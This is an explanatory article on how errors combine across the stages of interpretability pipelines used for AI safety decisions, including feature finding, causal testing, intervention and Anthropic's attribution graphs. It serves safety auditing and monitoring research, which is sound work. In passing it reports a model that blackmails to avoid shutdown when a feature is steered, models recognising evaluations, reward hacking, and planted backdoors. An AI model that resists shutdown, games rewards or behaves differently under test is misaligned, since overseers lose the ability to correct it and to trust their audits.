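# How errors compound in multi-stage interpretability pipelines used for safety decisions

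## What an interpretability pipeline is and which decisions it informs

Interpretability researchers study what an AI model computes internally, as opposed to what it outputs. Those in the mechanistic branch try to find the internal components that produce a particular behaviour, usually in stages. They look for concepts inside the model, test which ones cause the behaviour, and then change them to see whether the behaviour changes too. An interpretability pipeline is a series of steps like these, each using the output of the one before. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the search for a model's mechanisms as such a pipeline and names monitoring and auditing among its uses. Developers and auditors now use the results when they judge whether a model is safe, so a mistake in an early step can affect a safety decision.

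When testers prompt a model and read its answers, they can discover that it is able to misbehave, but if it doesn't misbehave, they learn only that those prompts did not bring the behaviour out. This limit is the starting point of the case for looking inside the model. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list deception that never shows in the output, and the absence of a capability, among the matters that call for examining a model's mechanisms.

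In a hypothetical case, a chatbot usually gives sound medical advice but occasionally tells a user to take a dangerous dose of a painkiller. Its developer wants to know why.

### Finding features

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The developer can't easily interpret an activation one neuron (roughly, one number) at a time, because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is that models represent more concepts than an activation has numbers, so concepts have to share neurons.

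Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction in the space of possible activations, or a fixed pattern across an activation's list of numbers, that researchers take to represent one concept. The further an activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is active. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation, since researchers have found concepts that no single direction captures.

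The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train to rebuild activations from a few active features drawn from a large dictionary. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write an activation x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is the direction of one feature and each f is its strength, which is zero for almost every feature on any given token. The term b is a constant. The last term, ε, is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. Training penalizes both the size of ε and the total strength of the active features, and the second penalty keeps the number of active features small. Marks and colleagues worked on Pythia-70M, a model far smaller than any commercial chatbot, and gave each dictionary 64 times as many features as the activation has numbers.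 The error was still between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations.

Features come out of this process without names, so a person or another AI model reads the passages on which each feature is most active and writes a label. In the painkiller case, the developer would run the SAE on activations from good and bad answers, pick the features that are more active in the bad ones, and perhaps end up with two, labeled "medication doses" and "reckless encouragement".

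At this stage, the dictionary may lack the feature that matters, or the feature may have a misleading label. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that fails to activate on "short" because a narrower feature for that one word has taken over part of its direction. Anyone using the broader feature as a detector would get false negatives. The dictionary also depends on chance, since two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half their features. The survey recommends treating an SAE's features as one workable decomposition among several, not as the true parts of the model.

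Instead of SAE features, a pipeline can start from plain neurons, which need no extra training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search does, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The later stages are much the same whichever unit researchers start from.

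### Testing which features are causes

A feature can be active while a model answers a question without affecting the answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an example in which researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active features that both seemed to be for "green", judging by their labels and top examples. Inhibiting one changed the answer from green to red, but inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature was for green as a hexadecimal colour code, and inhibiting it did change the answer when the researchers asked for the hex value of green.

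The same researchers then tested how well descriptions alone could identify the causal feature. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the model's answer, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates. A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when given only the top activating examples, and 0.355 when given the standard descriptions plus information about which later features each candidate feeds into. The groups were few and chosen to be hard, but within them Opus did only slightly better than guessing when it relied on the ordinary labels.

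So researchers intervene. In activation patching they run the model on two inputs that differ in the respect under study, replace one internal activation in the first run with its value from the second, and measure the change in the output. Marks and colleagues give the pair "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measure how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is" as the next word. If m is that measure, the effect of a component is

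effect = m(first run, with the component's value from the second run) − m(first run)

The chatbot's developer would pair a prompt that brings out the dangerous dose with a nearly identical one that does not, then patch "medication doses" and "reckless encouragement" in turn.

Patching each feature takes a separate run of the model, and a dictionary may hold millions of features. Researchers therefore start with attribution, a fast estimate that uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a component changes. They multiply the gradient by the difference between the component's values in the two runs. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of patching every component. The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly between the two values. Marks and colleagues found the estimate accurate for most of Pythia-70M but too low in the earliest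 layers, so they switched to a slower version that samples the gradient at ten points between the two values.

Components that score above some threshold, together with the connections between them, form a circuit: a small subset of the model that is supposed to produce the behaviour. To check a circuit, researchers use ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average. They ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much of the behaviour survives. The resulting score is the circuit's faithfulness:

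faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(everything ablated)) ÷ (m(full model) − m(everything ablated))

A faithfulness score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. For subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, circuits of fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, while circuits built from neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. But some of the nodes in the smaller circuits were uninterpretable reconstruction errors, and removing the ones in the model's main information channel badly disrupted the model. To get a circuit small enough to annotate by hand for agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold. The resulting circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning it reproduced about a fifth of the model's performance.

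At this stage, the estimate can rank the wrong features first, or patching can put the model into a state it would never reach by itself, creating an effect that would not appear in ordinary use.

### Intervening on the behaviour

Once a feature passes the causal test, the last step is to act on it. The developer can use ablation here too, or steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations during a run to strengthen the behaviour, or subtracting it to weaken the behaviour. For example, the developer might subtract "reckless encouragement" and count how many dangerous doses remain.

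There is good evidence that the whole pipeline can work. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from data in which gender perfectly predicted profession, so nothing in the data showed that gender was the wrong cue. On balanced test data, the classifier's output matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time. A human then read the features in the circuit and ablated those that looked irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and the match with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. Nobody had to know beforehand that gender was the problem. However, the task was narrow, the model was small, and a person could spot the flaw by reading the features.

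This stage can fail because the behaviour survives by another route or because the intervention damages something else. Barez and colleagues stress that a mechanism can pass a causal test without giving reliable control over the behaviour. One reason is the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a model make up for a component that researchers have removed.

### The decisions that use the results

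For years, much interpretability work pursued the distant goal of fully explaining how neural networks operate. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term programme of decomposing models completely and now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Another reason is that AI systems have been involved in real incidents that need explaining, including cyber exploits against real people and systems. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*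 (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems the team could help solve directly.

Of the four kinds of decision that draw on the results, the most visible is a developer's assessment of a model before release. Nanda, who heads the Google DeepMind team, gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of alignment if the model behaves well because it has recognised the test. Anthropic's assessors therefore steered the model to stop treating the situation as an evaluation, then tested it for misalignment. In its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a tool that turns activations into text, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). Developers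 also publish broader judgements, as Anthropic did in its Risk Report of August 2026.

An outside auditor faces much the same question but did not build the model. Shone and Dunlap tested methods for such auditors on models that researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours, such as backdoors, which appear only when a trigger is present. They compared each neuron in the altered model with its counterpart in the original, and the neurons helped an auditor find the behaviours that training had added. An auditor needs the model's weights to do this, and the developer of a commercial model decides who gets them.

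An incident investigation works in the opposite direction, from a known event back to its cause. Lindsey says these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its context drove the decision. The painkiller case would become an incident investigation if a user were harmed.

The last decision is what to monitor while a model is in use. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The researchers built probes, small classifiers that read activations, to detect it in real time. The choice of which signal to monitor can itself be a pipeline result. Researchers at Anthropic tested several features related to "desperation" in a scenario where a model can resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Claude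 Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, normally refuses, but it blackmailed when the researchers strengthened one of the features. Strengthening any of the others did not have this effect, so a team that chose a feature by its label alone could easily have monitored the wrong one.

### Two kinds of conclusion

Incident investigations and monitoring mostly need a causal claim, such as "this feature causes the behaviour". Release decisions and audits often rely instead on a null result, such as "we found no sign of a problem".

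Researchers can test the causal statement directly. Barez and colleagues break it into necessity (the behaviour goes away without the feature), sufficiency (the feature alone produces the behaviour) and specificity (the feature affects this behaviour and not others). A single experiment seldom tests all three. The blackmail result shows that strengthening one feature can bring about the behaviour, but not that the same feature would contribute if a model blackmailed someone unprompted. Whether the statement holds also depends on the inputs researchers use. The hex-code feature was a cause of the answer about colour codes but not of the answer about grass. Precision, the share of reported findings that are real, is the most important measure of quality here.

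The reliability of a null result depends on the pipeline's recall, the share of real problems it finds, which is much harder to determine. Researchers can catch a false causal claim by ablating the feature involved, but they can't patch or steer a feature that the SAE never learned. The later stages can then run correctly and still report nothing. To measure how often this happens, researchers need a method that does not depend on the same dictionary, or a model whose hidden flaw they already know.

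## How errors combine from one stage to the next

A feature that contributes to a behaviour reaches the end of a pipeline only if every stage passes it on. The dictionary has to contain it, attribution or patching has to pick it out, and the final intervention has to confirm it. The pipeline's recall therefore cannot exceed that of the stage with the lowest recall, and it is usually lower.

### The product rule

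For three stages, the recall of the whole is

recall = P(stage 1 finds it) × P(stage 2 keeps it, given that stage 1 found it) × P(stage 3 keeps it, given that stages 1 and 2 did)

P stands for probability, and "it" is a feature drawn at random from those that cause the behaviour. The rule always holds, but its second and third factors are conditional rates, which are hard to obtain. A team might know from one experiment how often SAEs learn a known concept, and from another, perhaps on a different model, how often attribution finds a known component. Multiplying those two rates gives the right answer only if the stages fail independently, meaning that a feature the first stage finds is neither easier nor harder than average for the second stage to find.

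Safety engineers use the same rule for assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) write the rule as P(A & B) = P(A) × P(B | A), which reduces to P(A) × P(B) when A and B are independent.

The accuracy of a real system can differ from the product of its stages' accuracies, as measurements from another field show. *Show Me the Answer* (2026) describes an AI system that finds items on dashboards by first cropping the image and then locating the target inside the crop. The first stage was wrong in 38 cases, but the final answer was still right in 14 of them. The second stage could find the target in a poor crop unless the crop left it out entirely. In another 15 cases, each stage was correct by its own measure but the final answer was wrong. As a remedy, the paper proposes a stricter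 test of the first stage that checks whether the crop is complete.

A later stage of an interpretability pipeline can similarly compensate for an earlier error. For example, if the SAE splits a concept between two neighbouring features, patching may still detect both.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the painkiller chatbot from the earlier example has 1,000 candidate features, of which 20 contribute to the dangerous doses. The SAE learns 80% of those 20. Attribution keeps 70% of the causal features it receives, and ablation on fresh prompts keeps 75% of those that remain. For simplicity, the SAE also learns all 980 non-causal features. Attribution wrongly passes 10% of them, and ablation wrongly passes 5% of those that reach it.

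| | Causal features left | Non-causal features left | Recall so far | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 980 | 100% | 2% |
| After the SAE | 16 | 980 | 80% | 1.6% |
| After attribution | 11.2 | 98 | 56% | 10% |
| After ablation | 8.4 | 4.9 | 42% | 63% |

(The fractions are averages over many such searches.)

Although 98% of the original candidates were irrelevant, most of the 13 or so features on the developer's final list are real, so the pipeline has worked well in that respect. But the developer cannot tell from the list that 11.6 causal features are missing. The SAE never learned 4 of them, attribution dropped 4.8, and ablation failed to confirm 2.8. A stricter final test would raise precision further but could not recover any of the missing features.

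Doctors face the same trade-off when they use one test to decide who gets the next. For tests A and B in series, *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* gives the formulas

sensitivity = A's sensitivity × B's sensitivity

specificity = A's specificity + (1 − A's specificity) × B's specificity

Sensitivity is the medical name for recall, and specificity is the share of healthy people the test correctly clears. HIV programmes typically begin with a highly sensitive test and follow it with a highly specific one. The order matters because someone who gets a false negative on the first test never gets the second, however good it is (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024, *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*).

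The chatbot's developer could follow the same advice and loosen the attribution threshold. Suppose attribution then keeps 90% of the causal features but lets through 30% of the others. After ablation, 10.8 causal and 14.7 non-causal features remain. Recall rises from 42% to 54%, and precision falls from 63% to 42%. Someone looking for a feature to steer would probably prefer the stricter threshold, while an auditor who may have to report finding nothing should prefer the looser one.

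A pipeline can also return to an earlier stage. Marks and colleagues kept the reconstruction error as a set of nodes in their circuits, so they could see that something outside the dictionary mattered, but not what it was. A team that sees a large error node can train a better dictionary and start again. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) first ran patching on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and used the result to decide where in the model to train the SAE. Loops like these recover misses that more careful checking of the old candidates would not, because they repeat the first stage.

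### When the stages do not fail independently

Now suppose that the developer knows the three recalls only from separate experiments, each run on all 20 causal features. The stages miss 4, 6 and 5 features respectively. If no feature is among the misses of two stages, the pipeline loses 15 and keeps 5, for a recall of 0.25. If the misses overlap as much as possible, the 4 and the 5 all lie within the 6, so the pipeline keeps 14 and the recall is 0.70. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. For three stages with recalls r₁, r₂ and r₃,

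max(0, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ − 2) ≤ joint recall ≤ min(r₁, r₂, r₃)

The product, 0.42, falls within a range of 0.25 to 0.70. Without some knowledge of how the misses overlap, the developer can't justify a narrower range.

There is some reason to expect that the stages tend to miss the same features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting point, and checked which features reappeared across them. Features that reappeared almost every time were active on 0.44% of tokens, against 0.18% for those that almost never did. Masking the stable features also affected the model's predictions much more, even when the researchers masked four times as many unstable features to compensate for their lower frequency. The features that an SAE learns reliably are thus likely to be the ones with effects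 large enough for later stages to detect, which would put the true recall above the product of the stages' individual recalls.

Munigety's results point the other way. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is the name that appears once. Munigety picked out the ten most selective features, meaning those far more active when a particular name was the recipient than when it was the giver. Among these ten, the more selective a feature was, the less its ablation tended to change the model's output (the correlation was −0.56). The feature for "Sid" was about 320 times more active when Sid was the recipient, and removing it lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.34. For "Jane" the ratio was only 19 and the drop was 1.16. In a pipeline that ranks features by selectivity and then tests them by ablation,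 the features ranked highest in the first stage would tend to show weaker effects in the second, which pushes recall towards the lower bound. Ten features in a small model can't establish a general rule, but they show that favourable dependence between stages isn't guaranteed.

Medical tests can disagree in this way too. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives the example of a PCR test for COVID-19 and an antibody test. Antibodies can take weeks to develop, and by then the infection may have cleared, so the PCR test may be negative. A rule that required both tests to be positive would miss many people whom one of them would catch.

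Shared prompts and a shared dictionary are two common causes of overlapping misses in interpretability. Suppose the chatbot recommends dangerous doses only when a user names one particular brand, and the developer's prompts never mention it. The relevant feature stays inactive, so a comparison of activations, an attribution score and an ablation will all miss it. Munigety saw a mild version of this. On names outside the original set of 16, none of the ten selected features was the most active one. Three other features were the most active instead. The SAE had already learned them, but they had not ranked at the top on the original prompts. A shared dictionary has a similar effect, because every method that relies on it misses the same concepts.

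Within a single chain, overlapping misses are harmless or even helpful, because a feature lost at one stage can't be lost again at a later one. They are harmful when a developer relies on a second method to catch what the first one missed.

### The case for redundancy

Multiplying recalls assumes that every step is necessary, and critics reasonably object that this makes careful work look bad. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied two such calculations to an assurance case about an AI model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. One was the product rule, and the other added up the doubts about each claim, which gives the lower Fréchet bound. Under both, adding any claim that was less than certain lowered confidence in the conclusion, so a more thorough case tended to score worse. Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed these calculations, no longer recommend them for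 general use because the results are so conservative. They keep them for some cases, such as a response plan in which the operator must detect an attack and then carry out each later step in time. Where two pieces of evidence support the same claim by different routes, they multiply the doubts instead. If testing gives 95% confidence and a separate analysis gives 90%, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%.

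A safety problem may well leave more than one trace. The fault in the chatbot could show up as an SAE feature, as an unusual pattern in plain neurons, and in the text that a natural language autoencoder produces from the activations. If there are three independent traces and the developer finds each with probability 0.42, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.42)³ ≈ 0.80

The developer needs only one trace to tell that something is wrong. Finding one is much easier than finding all 20 causal features, which the developer must do to remove the behaviour completely.

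Research on circuits supports combining methods. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each combination of discovery method and metric finds only part of GPT-2's well-studied circuit for the name-completion task, and different combinations find different parts. A team that pools the results will therefore cover more of the circuit than any one method does.

How much this helps depends on how independent the failures are. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion times. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail 10% of the time, and nine of the safeguards add nothing. For the three traces, the chance of finding at least one could be anywhere from 0.42, if the same problems escape every method, to 1.

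The formula can be badly wrong when its independence assumption fails. For the 20 causal features in the worked example, it gives a chance of about 1 in 54,000 of missing them all. That figure isn't credible, because features behind the same behaviour tend to respond to the same prompts, and a team usually looks for them in the same dictionary.

Repeating a method is an especially weak form of redundancy. Fanshawe and colleagues illustrate this with a stool test for bowel cancer. The first test caught 9 of 10 cancers. If a second test were independent of the first, the two together should catch 99%. But the second test missed the same patient, so the combined figure stayed at 90%. Ten patients are too few to be conclusive (the 95% interval runs from 60% to 98%), but the repeat test clearly added false positives, in 48 more of the 1,299 people without cancer.

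Retraining an SAE from a new starting point resembles that second stool test. The new SAE can learn many different features, which at first looks promising. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two SAEs with 131,000 features each had only 30% of their features in common. The share depends heavily on dictionary size. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches of 91.8%, 87.0% and 54.5% for dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 32,768 features. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, with 16,384 features, the average feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing, but few features were near that average. Most came back in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

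This split affects how much redundancy helps. Three runs would miss fewer than 2% of concepts if each run had an independent 75% chance of learning each concept, but 25% if the same three quarters of concepts turned up in every run and the rest in none. The real figure lies between the two. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features, taken together, occupy much the same region of activation space in each run, so a new SAE often divides up the same information differently instead of losing it. They then pooled features from many SAEs and built dictionaries from the ones that recurred most, with little loss in reconstruction. These dictionaries are more reproducible, but the selection favours common features over rare ones. Unstable features often respond to rare surface patterns such as fragments of words, and a backdoor's trigger could be such a pattern.

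Even methods that share neither prompts nor a dictionary can miss the same thing if the cause lies in the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) names two obstacles to finding circuits: the hydra effect and behaviours with several sufficient causes. In both cases, another part of the model can make up for a removed component, so two methods that remove one component at a time may both show no effect. Even when Munigety ablated 15 name features at once, GPT-2 small still got 98% of the test prompts right.

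The calculation should also include uncertainty about independence. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the two checks together gave 99.5% confidence. If the assessors are only 90% sure that the checks are different enough, confidence falls to 89.5%, which is less than they would have reported for testing alone.

### What a null result is worth

Bayes' rule turns a pipeline's recall into a figure for how much a null result should reassure anyone. Let the prior be the probability of a problem before the search. Then

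P(problem, given a null result) = prior × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ [prior × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prior) × (1 − false-alarm rate)]

Suppose the chatbot's developer starts with a 10% suspicion that the model has a hidden fault. The pipeline would detect such a fault 42% of the time, which treats the fault as leaving a single trace, and it raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models. After a null result the probability is

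0.10 × 0.58 ÷ (0.10 × 0.58 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.064

A search that raises no alarm lowers the probability of a problem from 10% to 6.4%, while an alarm would raise it to about 48%. An alarm would therefore be a strong reason to investigate, but the absence of one does little to clear the model, even though the search's false-alarm rate is low.

The Fréchet bounds alone allow a sensitivity anywhere from 0.25 to 0.70. The probability of a flaw after a null result would be 8.1% at the lowest sensitivity and 3.4% at the highest. Three independent traces would have a combined sensitivity of 0.80, and a null result from all three would lower the probability to about 2.5%, even though three traces raise more false alarms than one. If the second and third traces failed in the same cases as the first, the probability would stay near 6.4%. A developer can estimate sensitivity by running the pipeline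 on models with planted flaws, but a small number of models gives a wide interval.

The prior affects the result as much as the search does. With a prior of 50%, the same null result leaves a 38% probability. With a prior of 1%, it leaves 0.6%, but nearly all of that confidence was there before the search began. Some engineers regard this dependence on prior evidence as a strength. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) discusses a system that assessors are already 95% confident has no critical faults. After n hours of testing without a failure, they can expect about 10n more failure-free hours, far more than the test alone could support. This argument is only as strong as the grounds for the 95% confidence, which for a language model would have to come from outside the pipeline that produced the null result.

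### Selecting and testing on the same prompts

The worked example assumed that ablation used fresh prompts. That assumption was responsible for much of the gain in precision.

A measured effect is the true effect plus noise from the particular prompts used. When researchers keep the features with the largest measured effects, they tend to pick those whose noise happened to be large and positive. Measuring these features again on the same prompts reproduces the same noise, so the finding appears to be confirmed. On new prompts the noise is zero on average, so the measured effect usually shrinks.

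This bias grows with the number of candidates. The 980 non-causal features have a true effect of zero, but if the noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest of the 980 will typically measure about 0.32. In the worked example, if the last stage repeated the attribution test on the same prompts, all 98 false findings would pass again. Precision would stay at 10% instead of rising to 63%, and the developer would have a second "confirmation" of each false finding.

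Neuroscientists use the term "double dipping" for selecting and then analyzing results with the same data. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) warned that this distorts the results and invalidates statistical tests, unless the results are inherently independent of the selection. Small samples make the distortion worse. In *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) simulated pairs of unrelated variables and found that the correlations that passed a significance test by chance ranged from about 0.5 to 0.75 with 15 data points, and from about 0.2 to 0.25 with 100. A large effect measured on only a few prompts is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

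*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that using data twice does not always invalidate an inference, and gives examples. If a team decides in advance to test every feature in one layer, for instance, noise in the measurements does not affect the choice, so there is no bias to correct. Bias arises when the team chooses features by the same effect it then reports.

Ablating Munigety's chosen features had less effect when the prompts changed. On sentences like those used to select the features, ablating one lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.89 on average. With new places and objects, the drop was 0.79. In a separate test, Munigety changed the sentence structure instead, to "After Mary and Tom arrived at the store, it was Tom who handed a book to", and the drop was 0.42, although the features were nearly as active as before. Part of the decline may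 come from having selected the features on the original kind of sentence, but the model may also process the new structure differently, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. In either case, 0.42 is the more useful figure for a developer who plans to steer a deployed chatbot, because users will not stick to the template.

Evaluating circuits on new prompts does not fix a poor selection criterion. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four circuit-discovery methods with 30 random seeds per task, using separate prompts for discovery and evaluation. When two circuits of the same size came from the same method, the one with the better faithfulness score sometimes performed worse on the evaluation prompts. In one group of such pairs, choosing by faithfulness lowered performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

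## Reconstruction error: Anthropic's attribution graphs

In the worked example, the SAE missed 4 of the 20 causal features and passed on the other 16 intact. Real dictionaries also lose part of almost every activation they rebuild. If researchers run a model on the rebuilt activations, each layer starts from a slightly wrong input. This loss is unusually well documented for circuit tracing, a method Anthropic published in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) develops the method on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model.

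### Replacing part of the model

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention copies information between token positions, and a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

Circuit tracing replaces the MLPs with transcoders. An SAE rebuilds an activation from features, whereas a transcoder takes what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, using a few active features in between. Because these features stand in for the computation itself, researchers can calculate directly how much one feature contributes to another. Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. The predicted output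 of the MLP at layer n is

ŷₙ = W₁ₙa₁ + W₂ₙa₂ + … + Wₙₙaₙ

Here aₖ is the list of feature activations at layer k, and Wₖₙ holds the weights that convert them into output at layer n.

The cross-layer design shortens the chains researchers have to follow. On a prompt pairing capitals with countries, ordinary per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made entirely of Copenhagen features, and missing any one step would have cut off everything before it. The cross-layer version collapsed the path into features at the first layer. But if the model does repeat the step at each layer, the replacement works differently from the original.

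The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token on average, and left a reconstruction error of 11.5%. For Haiku, a dictionary of 30 million features, with about 235 active per token on average, left an error of 21.7%.

The researchers then ran the 18-layer model with transcoders in place of all its MLPs. The error averaged 11.5% per layer, which was enough to make this replacement model choose a different next token from the original on 50% of the test prompts. The two models would probably agree more often on ordinary text, because the test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

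### How an error travels through the layers

Let eₙ be the difference between the replacement model's residual stream and the original's as they enter layer n. After that layer the difference is roughly

eₙ₊₁ ≈ Jₙeₙ + rₙ

Jₙ is the layer's Jacobian, a table of how fast each number in its output changes with each number in its input. The first term is the error from earlier layers after this layer has transformed it, and rₙ is the new error from imitating the layer's MLP imperfectly. The two terms are harder to separate with cross-layer transcoders, because a distorted early feature also writes directly to later layers. The formula is a linear approximation, so it is reliable only while the errors are small.

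Each new error passes through the Jacobians of all the layers after it. Suppose that each of the 17 MLPs in the 18-layer model (the first layer has none) adds an error of size 1, always in the same direction. If the layers neither amplify nor damp errors, the total at the end is 17. The total rises to about 41 if every layer amplifies the inherited error by 10%, and falls to about 8 if every layer damps it by 10%. With no amplification or damping, but with new errors in unrelated directions, the errors partly cancel and the total is about 4.

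In a real model, the direction of an error determines which of these happens. Layers add to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, so an error persists by default. A later layer can cancel the error by writing something that opposes it, and an error in a direction that no later component reads has no effect. An error grows when it lies in a direction that later layers amplify. It can also change the attention patterns and send a token's information to the wrong place, a sudden change that the formula describes poorly. At the output, an error is visible only if it changes the top-ranked token, so confident predictions tend to survive.

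The transcoders were also trained only on the original model's activations. In the replacement model, they receive inputs that earlier transcoders have distorted, so their own errors are likely to be larger than in training.

### From the replacement model to a graph

To explain a single output, Ameisen and colleagues removed the accumulated error. For one prompt, they measured the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoders' prediction, and added it back as a constant. They also froze the attention patterns and the scaling factors the model uses to normalize its activations. With these changes, eₙ is zero at every layer, and the model with transcoders produces exactly the same output on that prompt as the original model.

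Anthropic's researchers then drew an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and the reconstruction errors that were added back. An edge's strength is the activation of its source node multiplied by a fixed weight. Freezing the attention patterns and scaling factors makes the links between features linear, so the total input to a feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. In the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path runs from "plays" and "sport" to features for naming a sport. Another runs from features for Jordan to features for basketball, and the two paths together lead to the output "basketball".

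An error node has edges going out but none coming in. Suppose the painkiller chatbot's graph shows a total input of 10 to "reckless encouragement", of which 4 comes from "medication doses", 1 from a token and 5 from an error node. The sum is correct, but half of it has no known cause. That half may come from a feature for one brand that the dictionary never learned, or from many small inaccuracies in features it did learn. The developer can't trace it any further back.

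Ameisen and colleagues scored graphs in two ways. The completeness score is the share of the important nodes' inputs that does not come from error nodes. The replacement score is stricter, counting only influence that can be followed from the output back to the prompt. On one example prompt, cross-layer transcoders scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Per-layer transcoders had nearly the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37.

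The product rule accounts for most of that gap. If error nodes supply 20% of every node's input, a two-step path keeps 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of its influence, and a four-step path keeps 41%. For the prompt about capitals, the average path had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Applying the rule to these lengths and the two completeness scores gives about 0.60 and 0.40, close to the measured replacement scores. The lengths and the scores come from different prompts, so the agreement may be partly luck.

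A full graph is too big to read, so the researchers remove the less influential nodes, which loses more of the explanation. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, the graph's completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the 55 nodes kept at the default setting, and 0.58 with 27 nodes. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, estimates that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The published case studies are therefore selected successes and don't represent the typical result.

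In one failure that matters for safety, the researchers gave Haiku a request for password-stealing malware with the words misspelled and oddly capitalized, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. Ameisen and colleagues point out that such a prompt looks little like the text the transcoders were trained on. Attackers write prompts like this on purpose, so the transcoders are likely to be weakest on some of the inputs a safety team most wants to understand.

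Freezing the attention patterns also leaves gaps in the graph, and no error node marks them. When the researchers asked Haiku which year the Second World War ended and offered three options, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, because that step depended on the attention patterns. A graph can therefore have a good completeness score and still omit the most interesting part of the computation.

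### Checking the graph by perturbation

A graph describes the local replacement model, which may reach the right answer in a different way from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treated each graph as a set of hypotheses and tested them on the original model. They usually reversed the sign of the activations in a group of related features, then checked whether later features and the output changed as the graph predicted.

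For "36+59", the graph had one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit changed to 8, as it would for 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The separate pathways are therefore well supported, but the exact arithmetic within them is less certain.

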